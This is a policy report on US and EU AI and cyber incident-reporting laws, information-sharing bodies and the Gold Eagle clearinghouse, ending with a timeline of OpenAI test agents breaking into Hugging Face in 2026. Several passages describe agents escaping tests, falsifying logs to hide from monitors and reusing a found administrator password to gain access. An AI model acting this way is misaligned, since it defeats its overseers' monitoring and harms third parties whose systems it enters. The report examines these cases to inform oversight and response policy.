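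HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* notes that CIPAC also worked outside the open-meetings law, though CyberScoop presents closed meetings as a key difference between the two bodies. Control over membership looks like the more important change. Companies organized their own sector councils under CIPAC, but CISA will appoint the members of ANCHOR-CI. That could let CISA bring in an AI developer quickly, even though AI is not a critical infrastructure sector of its own. It could also make members more careful about criticizing CISA. Because the secretary created ANCHOR-CI, another secretary could presumably close it as abruptly as CIPAC was closed.

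### Whether sharing improves defense

The best data on sharing come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA system that sends technical warnings from computer to computer. Participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The inspector general blamed weak outreach for part of the decline. The system costs about $1 million a month.

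The number of warnings shared fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency stopped sharing over security concerns, as The Record reported. It then rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. Most of that increase would disappear if one security company left. The company joined in March 2024 and was supplying 89 percent of the collection open to all participants.

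The quality of the shared information has also been a problem. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving it, and Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) reported that participants did not always get what they needed to deal with a threat. A company learns little from an internet address unless it also knows what the attacker was doing there. Attackers can also change addresses within hours, so a late warning may lead defenders to look for a server that is no longer in use.

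Some federal agencies have acted as if the benefits were modest. The Intelligence Community's Office of Inspector General found that the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use the automated system to receive warnings in 2023 or 2024. CISA itself stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 after deciding that their successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff.

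Official reviews of the Act are still fairly positive. GAO concluded in 2025 that it had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others, and IC OIG found that sharing improved over 2023 and 2024. But these reviews mostly assess whether agencies follow the Act and whether information is shared. They don't compare break-ins at companies that received warnings with those at companies that didn't.

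Outside groups disagree about whether the Act increased information sharing. CNAS argues that it has "demonstrably strengthened" American defenses by giving companies the confidence to share. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, replies that the Act did not increase sharing, citing the automated system's failures. Both can be partly right, since the automated system is only one channel. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to the Salt Typhoon break-ins, in which companies worked directly with the FBI. MSSP Alert reports that nine of the 14 federal agencies GAO examined in an earlier review shared information through ISACs. Federal counts leave out much of what ISAC members share with each other.

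For its 2025 review, DHS OIG asked 135 users of the automated system for their views, and only ten replied, all private companies. The companies it interviewed found the system useful, but firms that had come to ignore it were presumably less likely to reply. The evidence for sharing is strongest when analysts who know each other exchange a few well-explained warnings during a live attack. It is much weaker for large automated feeds, although an AI agent might move too fast for defenders to use any other method.

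## Laws that require companies to report incidents

Companies share incidents with JCDC and their ISACs voluntarily, but some laws require certain companies to report certain incidents. The main federal one, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), covers cyber incidents and has not yet taken effect. Congress has passed no equivalent for AI, so in the US, AI developers' reporting duties come from state laws, mainly in California and New York.

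### Who must report under CIRCIA

CIRCIA became law on March 15, 2022, and its two reporting deadlines are in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*. A covered company must tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" the incident happened. If it pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too small to count as a serious incident. The company must also send updates until it tells CISA the incident is over.

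Congress left CISA to decide by rule which companies to cover, and CISA proposed a rule in April 2024. It would apply to organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that are too large to count as small businesses under government limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Hospitals, communications providers and certain defense contractors would have to report whatever their size. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organizations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the proposal would very probably cover the large AI developers.

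The statute also sets a minimum for which incidents count. An incident must, for example, cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, disrupt a company's operations, or give someone unauthorized access through a compromised cloud provider. Break-ins requested by the system's owner don't count, such as when a bank hires testers to attack its network. That exclusion would cover an AI agent attacking a server whose owner had agreed to the test, but not the same agent if it got onto someone else's server.

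CIRCIA requires the affected company, the one that "experiences" the incident, to report it. If a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, CIRCIA doesn't require the developer to report what happened on them, although the developer may know far more about the agent than the hospital does. The hospital's report must include any identifying details it has about whoever it reasonably believes was responsible, so CISA could learn the developer's name from the report only if the hospital had worked it out.

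### What CISA can do with a report, or without one

CISA must review each report immediately and pass it to the relevant sector agencies within 24 hours. If the incident is part of a continuing threat, CISA must also send warnings that don't identify the victim. If the company and CISA each took all the time they are allowed, the sector agency would learn of the incident four days after the company recognized it.

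If CISA has reason to believe that a company has kept quiet, it can take these steps, which appear in the same title of the U.S. Code:

1. CISA's director asks the company for information.
2. If the company gives no adequate answer within 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena, a legal demand for the information. The director cannot delegate this decision.
3. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director may refer the case to the attorney general, who can sue in federal court.
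4. The court may punish the company for contempt.

State and local governments are exempt from all four steps. CIRCIA sets no fine for missing the original deadline, though it requires CISA to write procedures for other penalties, such as barring a company from federal contracts.

CIRCIA will let CISA make a company explain what happened in an incident, but it gives CISA no power to make the company disconnect a server or switch off a model. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security firm CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that the law will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority", which is true only of its power to demand information.

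Congress also barred federal, state and local authorities from using information that came solely from a company's report to CISA to regulate or penalize that company. This ban doesn't apply to an authority that lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Journalists and competitors can't get the reports through freedom of information requests, and the same protection covers voluntary reports.

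Answers to a subpoena get much less protection than reports do. CISA may give the answers to prosecutors or regulators, who may use them against the company, so a company is safer reporting than waiting for CISA to find out. But reporting does not make the company immune. Agencies can use a report to prosecute a crime arising from the incident, and a regulator that learns the same facts from another source can act on them.

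### The delayed final rule

CIRCIA's reporting requirements are not binding until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then its own targets of May and September 2026. Companies had complained that the proposed rule would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, overlap with other rules and collect sensitive information about victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA scheduled more public meetings for March and April 2026 to hear those objections.

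MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and that it was still under review on November 11. CISA does not appear to have published it by the start of December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027, but its contents are still unknown and may differ from the proposal.

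It is not yet clear how much duplicate reporting will remain. A company can skip the report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency similar information on a similar timetable, but only once CISA and that agency have signed an agreement to share it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

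### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two state laws require the AI developer, not the victim, to report incidents. Both apply to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

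New York copied California's definition of a reportable event almost word for word. A "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
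- Someone loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury. Neither law defines "loss of control".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but had not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft to either state, although stolen weights are a standard example of an AI emergency. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was broader. It covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

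The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | The Office of Emergency Services | The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services |
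| Who receives the 24-hour report | Police or another suitable authority | Police or another suitable authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to order a halt | None | None |

The 24-hour deadline applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, but most kinds of critical safety incident require someone to have been hurt already. Suppose an agent is loose in a hospital's network and could shut down its ventilators at any moment. Read literally, neither law requires a report within 24 hours unless the agent has already injured a patient or deceived its developer. A court might read the laws more broadly, and few developers would want to defend the literal reading after a death. But the text would be little help to a lawyer who had to decide during the emergency whether the company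 must report it.

Both laws require frontier developers of any size to report incidents, but they fine only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue for failing to do so. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of being sued by the state attorney general is probably a greater deterrent.

RAISE bars large developers from operating a model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which is the closest the law comes to a power to halt a model. This is mainly a registration requirement, because the law does not let DIGIT reject or cancel a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. The statement could still help in an emergency, because it must name three people whom officials can contact. DIGIT can also write rules that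 require more information after an incident.

Members of the public can report incidents to either state. Both offices may pass reports to federal agencies, but neither has to, so CISA might never see a report that a developer filed on time. Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### The European comparison

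The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than the American states' and has no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. It includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

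A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives developers that sign it more specific deadlines. They have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

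### Whether federal action could end the state duties

On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later. The order cannot cancel that law or California's. Federal officials would have to persuade a court to strike a state law down or find a federal law that overrides it.

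New York has continued its preparations by opening its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul has accused the administration of ignoring AI safety and is looking for ways to extend the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

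Congress is the bigger threat to both state laws because it could override them with a single clause. The administration wants one federal AI law instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring developers to report incidents, the main reporting law left would be CIRCIA, which depends on the victim to report.

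Federal agencies could also weaken SB 53 through their contracts. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A military contract that required secrecy about a model's failures might therefore keep the developer from reporting them to California.

A federal standard could leave the state duties in place. Either state can let developers follow federal reporting standards that are at least as strict as its own, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable this way, because a developer that chose to follow it and then failed to do so would violate state law. In November, the president's AI task force was still only discussing national reporting standards.

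### One incident under all the laws

Suppose on a Monday in February 2027, a large AI developer in California discovers that an agent it was testing over the weekend got into a web hosting company's servers and copied customer files. Nobody has been hurt, and the hosting company has not noticed. The developer also sells the model in New York and the EU. Assume CISA's rule has taken effect roughly as proposed.

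| Who might be told | Must the developer tell them? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | No | None |
| CISA | Only if the agent also did substantial damage to the developer's own systems | 72 hours |
| New York's DIGIT | Only if the agent's deception makes this a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Only on the same condition | 15 days |
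| The EU's AI Office | Probably, if the breach is serious | Five days for developers that signed the code |
| The hosting company's customers, other users of the agent, and the public | No | None |

Whether the developer has to report to the states depends on how the agent got out. If it used an open connection, the developer probably owes neither state a report. If it falsified its logs to hide from the staff monitoring it, the developer itself judges, at least at first, whether the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the risk was small. The exception for tests might not apply, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to bring out deception.

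The hosting company would have to report the theft to CISA if the company is large enough to fall under the rule and the theft counts as substantial. It would have 72 hours from when it reasonably believes there has been an incident, which could be months after the theft if nobody tells it. Other laws for publicly traded companies or particular industries might also require it to report, but again only once it finds out.

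None of the incident-reporting laws compared here requires the developer to warn the hosting company, though a responsible developer would call that Monday, and one that stayed silent might be held liable in a later lawsuit. If the agent had left a working password behind, the hosting company could remain exposed even if the developer met every deadline that applied to it. If the same incident had happened in December 2026, the developer would have had even fewer duties, because neither CIRCIA's reporting rule nor RAISE was in force.

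### Whether compulsory reports make companies less candid

Opponents of compulsory reporting argue that it can leave the government knowing less. Lawyers would have to vet the early, informal warnings that companies now give an ISAC, and would probably advise waiting until the deadline and reporting only what the law requires. Staff may also stop writing down suspicions if doing so could start the 72-hour reporting period. Companies afraid of penalties may flood the government with reports of trivial events, as industry groups warned CISA.

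Voluntary reporting has not worked very well for AI, as developers' late disclosures of their agents' breakouts show. A legal duty also helps a company's safety staff, who can tell a reluctant executive that the law requires the report. SB 53 supports them further by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities.

The strength of the objection depends on what the government can do with a report. It is fairly weak against CIRCIA, which limits how regulators can use reports and treats companies more harshly if they have to be subpoenaed. It is stronger against SB 53 and RAISE, which keep incident reports out of public records but don't stop the state from using a report against the developer that filed it. Both laws also let the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety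 framework. An honest account of how an agent escaped could be the best evidence that the developer broke its framework, and RAISE directs DIGIT to consider sending reports to the attorney general.

California and New York could copy CIRCIA's limits. Their attorneys general would then have to prove violations from other evidence, which might be hard when the developer holds nearly all of it. That tradeoff seems reasonable for the first few days of an emergency, when officials need facts more than penalties. There is little evidence yet on how developers behave under either approach. Starting in 2027, California must publish anonymized annual summaries of the reports it reviews, and New York must do the same starting in 2028.

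## The proposed AI-ISAC and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

California and New York will each have a state office that receives some reports of AI incidents, but no federal body is responsible for collecting AI developers' warnings and passing them on. The Trump administration called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) in July 2025, but it does not appear to exist yet. The administration also built Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find, which began work in July 2026 but does not cover AI systems that misbehave.

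### What the AI Action Plan asks for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes an AI-ISAC among its measures to protect critical infrastructure. The White House reasoned that AI can help infrastructure companies defend themselves, but that using it "exposes those AI systems to adversarial threats", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. For example, if a power company uses a model to help balance the grid, attackers can try to tamper with the model.

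Homeland Security would lead the center with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. The center is meant to "promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

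The wording covers only information sharing. It gives the center no role in coordinating a response or stopping a system, and a policy document could not have given the center power over companies anyway.

The phrase "AI-security threat" clearly covers a hacker who poisons a model's training data, but it may not cover an agent that ignores its instructions during a developer's own test, because there is no attacker. Whoever writes the center's charter could define the phrase to include both.

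The plan separately calls for changes to CISA's incident response playbooks to account for AI, including a requirement that agencies' security chiefs consult their chief AI officers. Consultation would help because a security team that finds an AI agent copying files at night may not know whether the agent is supposed to be doing that. But CISA wrote the playbooks for civilian federal agencies, so the changes would not give hospitals or AI developers any guidance.

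### Still under discussion

On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" contained a couple of options for the AI-ISAC, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He knew of no launch date. Officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership and didn't want to duplicate what companies already had.

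Who leads the center could determine whether it lasts. Homeland Security closed CIPAC, its council for infrastructure companies, with almost no warning, and MS-ISAC had to start charging towns when its federal money ended. An AI-ISAC inside Homeland Security might get classified intelligence sooner, but a later secretary could shut it down. A center owned by AI developers would be harder for a secretary to close, but hospitals and utilities might doubt that it would warn them promptly about its owners' products.

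Andersen also said the government wanted to get the center right so that industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group." Six months afterwards, on August 4, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, more than 120 technology organizations associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, published a draft plan for such a group, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

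Andersen had become CISA's acting director by that month. The government does not appear to have launched the AI-ISAC by the start of December 2026, more than 16 months after the White House proposed it.

### Whether AI needs its own center

The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing information-sharing center, thinks a new one is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. Part of an ISAC's job is to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. The IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats, and other ISACs also follow these threats and exchange warnings through a national council. The government can already share what it knows about AI threats with these centers.

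The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center might take over some of its work. But its argument is convincing when a criminal uses AI to commit a familiar crime. A bank that receives a fake invoice by email needs the address of the attacker's server, whether a person or a model wrote the message, and the financial sector's ISAC can supply it. Another center would give a small security team one more set of warnings to read, and federal auditors have already asked CISA to consider whether there are too many channels.

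The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. The case for it is that companies in many sectors use the same models. A single model might run in a hospital's records system, a bank's help desk and a water company's maintenance software. If an update made it unreliable, each sector's ISAC would see a few odd reports, while the developer could see the pattern in its own logs.

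The comparison with phishing is weak for the same reason. Phishing has no manufacturer that could join an ISAC, warn the other members and withdraw the product. But a few companies make most of the leading AI models, and an ISAC without them would miss much of the best information.

The IT-ISAC could respond by recruiting those developers and opening its AI forums to other sectors. That would probably be quicker and cheaper than creating a new AI-ISAC, especially given how long the administration has spent on a memo. But the IT-ISAC's argument considers only attackers who use AI, and omits AI systems that cause problems without an attacker.

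### What members could share

Most ISAC warnings contain a server's address or a file's digital fingerprint, and a misbehaving AI agent may leave neither. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because the public eventually hears about breaches but not about an agent that tested a limit and failed.

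Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a database. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and tries to use it to give itself more access, but the password has expired. Nobody has been harmed, there is no attacker, and the company almost certainly has no legal duty to report anything. Another company using the same agent might have a password that still works. It would want to know:

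- the model and version, the instructions the agent had, and the tools it could use
- what the agent did, in order, and what it tried after it was blocked
- which safeguard stopped it, and which ones it got past
- a test that would show whether other agents do the same

An existing ISAC could circulate such a report, but its analysts would need new skills to judge it and could not easily ask the developer whether other customers had seen the same thing. When it announced SAFE, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, said the industry has "no broadly adopted community framework" for sharing AI failures confidentially. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share some information about risks from their models, but the hospitals and banks that use those models are not members.

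The SAFE draft covers this kind of report in more detail than the one-sentence description of the AI-ISAC. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly notify any organization affected. Joint reviews would look at the tools, the monitoring and the people in charge as well as the model. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings, and no single vendor would control the findings.

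Prompt notice to affected organizations would be an improvement, since neither CIRCIA nor the state laws on AI incidents require a developer to warn a company that the developer's agent has broken into. But it would still be only a promise between members. SAFE was still a draft when its backers asked for comments in August, and a developer worried about lawsuits could decline to join.

### The order that created Gold Eagle

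While officials discussed the AI-ISAC, AI models became very good at finding flaws in software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its products in its October 2026 update, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The previous record, set a month earlier, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the normal monthly number. Microsoft attributed the increase to bug hunting with language models. Attackers can use similar models, so software makers need to hear about flaws quickly, without dozens of researchers sending them the same report.

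President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 addressed this problem. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury had 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The order gave the clearinghouse these jobs:

- coordinating searches for software flaws, so that two teams don't examine the same program
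- finding flaws and checking that they are real
- deciding which flaws to fix first, and coordinating the fixes and the distribution of patches

The AI industry and infrastructure companies take part through "voluntary collaboration". The order's voluntary review of new models before release is separate from the clearinghouse.

The White House announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days after the deadline. White House (2026) describes the clearinghouse as relying on the government's "existing authorities and resources", so it brought no new power over software makers and apparently no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for Gold Eagle in fiscal year 2027.

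### From an AI-found flaw to a patch

Gold Eagle handles the first part of the process, then passes reports to an older system called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run VINCE since 2020, and CISA already used it to connect people who find flaws with the companies that can fix them.

Suppose a security firm's AI model finds a way to take over a program that hospitals and water companies both use. The report would go through these steps:

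1. **Receipt.** The firm sends its report to Gold Eagle's intake platform, which the Software Engineering Institute helped to build.
2. **Validation.** Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real, since AI models can produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. Officials have not explained how these checks work. In CISA's usual process, analysts ask the software's maker to confirm the claim, and a laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary, according to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026).
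3. **Deduplication.** Gold Eagle compares the report with others and merges or removes repeats. Ten researchers using the same model could easily find the same flaw in one week.
4. **Opening a case.** If the report meets CISA's standards, it opens a case in VINCE, as Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, explains. An analyst then connects the firm with the software's maker.
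5. **Writing the fix.** The maker prepares a patch. A White House official said that a team of industry and government engineers would help decide which flaws to fix first and fix them.
6. **Disclosure.** CISA, the maker and the firm try to publish at the same time, which is the goal set out in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Users then learn about the flaw when they can do something about it.
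7. **Patching.** The hospitals and water companies install the patch, or leave the program as it is.

Some early accounts put these steps in a different order. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, describes VINCE receiving reports and referring them to Gold Eagle. In CISA's August description, reports go from Gold Eagle to VINCE. People who find flaws by traditional methods should still report them directly to VINCE.

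The government can't compel the maker to write a patch at step 5 or private owners to install it at step 7. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the legal basis for this work is the power to receive information about vulnerabilities and set policies for coordinating their disclosure. Civilian federal agencies have patching deadlines only because CISA set them in a separate binding directive.

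### Who runs it and who takes part

The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media reported that officials did not specify at the launch which agency would oversee Gold Eagle's daily operations. That could matter if two agencies disagreed about whether to withhold information about a flaw or warn people immediately.

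The university institute may reassure companies that are wary of giving secrets to the government, because as a federally funded research center it must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private firms. But it owes full disclosure of its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, advises companies to find out what the institute's staff can see, and questions how the Treasury can direct a center that the Defense Department sponsors.

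CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House would not name the companies involved, describing them only as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". Developers of open-source AI models also take part, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. An official told The Record that the search for flaws would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and SC Media expected Anthropic to participate.

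Smaller organizations could gain the most. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that sharing would "level the playing field" for local governments and others that can't search for flaws themselves. But Gold Eagle does not install patches, so a town with one technician would have a longer list of them to install.

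### What protects a company that reports

Details of an unpatched flaw are dangerous, so a company takes a risk by sending them to anyone. The main legal protection for companies that do is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which could lapse again in December. When Gold Eagle launched, a senior official told The Record that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act.

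Even if the Act is renewed, companies' reports might not be fully protected. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government, or that it uses the channel the Act requires for full protection. Homeland Security's program for protected infrastructure information could also protect material from public disclosure and regulatory use, but only if the material qualifies. As of late July, the administration had not published rules on how Gold Eagle would keep reports confidential.

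By September, lawyers were still telling clients to check the Act's coverage. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, suggests that contracts or new government policies could fill the gaps. A contract could bind its parties to secrecy, but it could not stop a customer who had not signed it from suing a software maker over a flaw.

The people who find flaws have even less legal certainty. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge researchers who break into systems in good faith to test their security. A later administration could withdraw this policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. A researcher whose AI model strayed from its test and damaged a stranger's server would have good reason to consult a lawyer before reporting what the model found.

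Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at the security company Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that firms may hesitate most to report flaws that have no fix yet. Gold Eagle most needs reports of those flaws. A collection of them would be valuable to foreign spies, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering such data in federal systems could attract attackers. When Gold Eagle launched, officials were still building a way to send information about flaws to the right people without leaks.

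### No published results

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had "already begun" to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. SecurityWeek noted that the White House also did not say which AI models were involved or how the flaws were ranked. No results appear to have become public by the start of December.

The surge in patches is not evidence that Gold Eagle works, because Microsoft can find and fix flaws in its own products without it. A large number of reports would not prove much either, because CISA's automated system for sharing threat data grew rapidly in 2024 mostly due to one company. More useful measures would include how many reports turned out to be real and new, and how long owners took to install the patch.

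Ranking flaws may be the most valuable part of the work. Microsoft's count of flaws for the year passed 4,000 in October, but only 26 of them had entered CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, according to Hackaday. A hospital that could identify the next 26 could safely postpone fixing many of the others. Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. CISA and Carnegie Mellon already share a method for sorting flaws by urgency, and it is not yet clear whether Gold Eagle can improve on it.

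### Why Gold Eagle could not handle a misbehaving AI system

A software flaw stays where it is while people decide what to do about it. An AI agent may keep acting, so almost every step of the process would work differently:

| Step | Software flaw | Misbehaving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a report | The finder names the program and version | The developer may be the only one who knows, and there may be no flaw to name |
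| Validate it | Someone repeats the attack on a test machine | The agent may not do the same thing twice |
| Remove duplicates | Analysts look for the same mistake in the same code | Similar behavior may have different causes |
| Disclose it | Usually after a patch is ready | Possible victims need to know immediately |
| Fix it | The maker writes a patch | Someone must cut off the agent's access first, and a lasting fix may require retraining the model |

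The biggest difference is the timing of disclosure. Gold Eagle's partners keep a flaw quiet because publicity would help attackers before users could protect themselves. If an AI agent had stolen passwords to a cloud provider, keeping the theft quiet until the agent's developer found a lasting fix would give the agent more time to use them.

Gold Eagle also lacks the staff and authority for this work. Its engineers sort reports and help fix code, and the public descriptions don't mention a team that could trace an agent across several companies at night. Gold Eagle could not order the originating developer to shut the agent down. In its alert, Wiley Rein tells companies to report active incidents through their existing channels, not Gold Eagle.

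Executive Order 14409 mentions AI agents as tools of criminals. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". It doesn't specify who should respond when an agent does this without anyone's instructions.

Some problems with AI models could still count as vulnerabilities under the statute behind CISA's disclosure program, which defines a vulnerability as any attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control. A trick that makes a model reveal other users' files would probably qualify, and the model's developer could fix it much like any other flaw. A model's tendency to lie to the people testing it would be much harder to describe in those terms.

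A single incident could involve both. If an agent escaped from a test through an unknown flaw in another company's software, the developer should report the flaw to Gold Eagle so that the software's maker could patch it before other agents or hackers found it. The patch could protect thousands of other users, but it would not stop the agent that had already escaped, which would still have any passwords it had collected while escaping.

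## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the federal response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. The case is a useful test of the federal cyber arrangement because the agents committed an ordinary computer intrusion, which the arrangement exists to handle. The two companies contained it themselves, so it was an AI incident rather than an AI emergency. But OpenAI took a week after the break-in ended to work out that its own agents were responsible.

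### Timeline of the response

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Others come from a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the investigation contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

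| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity in a cyber test. The staff on call advise that the test can continue. |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service. It takes the service offline, adds safeguards and resumes cyber tests. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out. |
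| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system broke in and that it has told law enforcement. It does not know which model was involved. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI's staff to the cyber test. They begin stopping it about five and a half hours later. |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence. OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and blocks the test completely. |
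| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down work on the main model involved and its close relatives. |
| August 5 | OpenAI presents findings at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two research organizations publish a separate analysis. |

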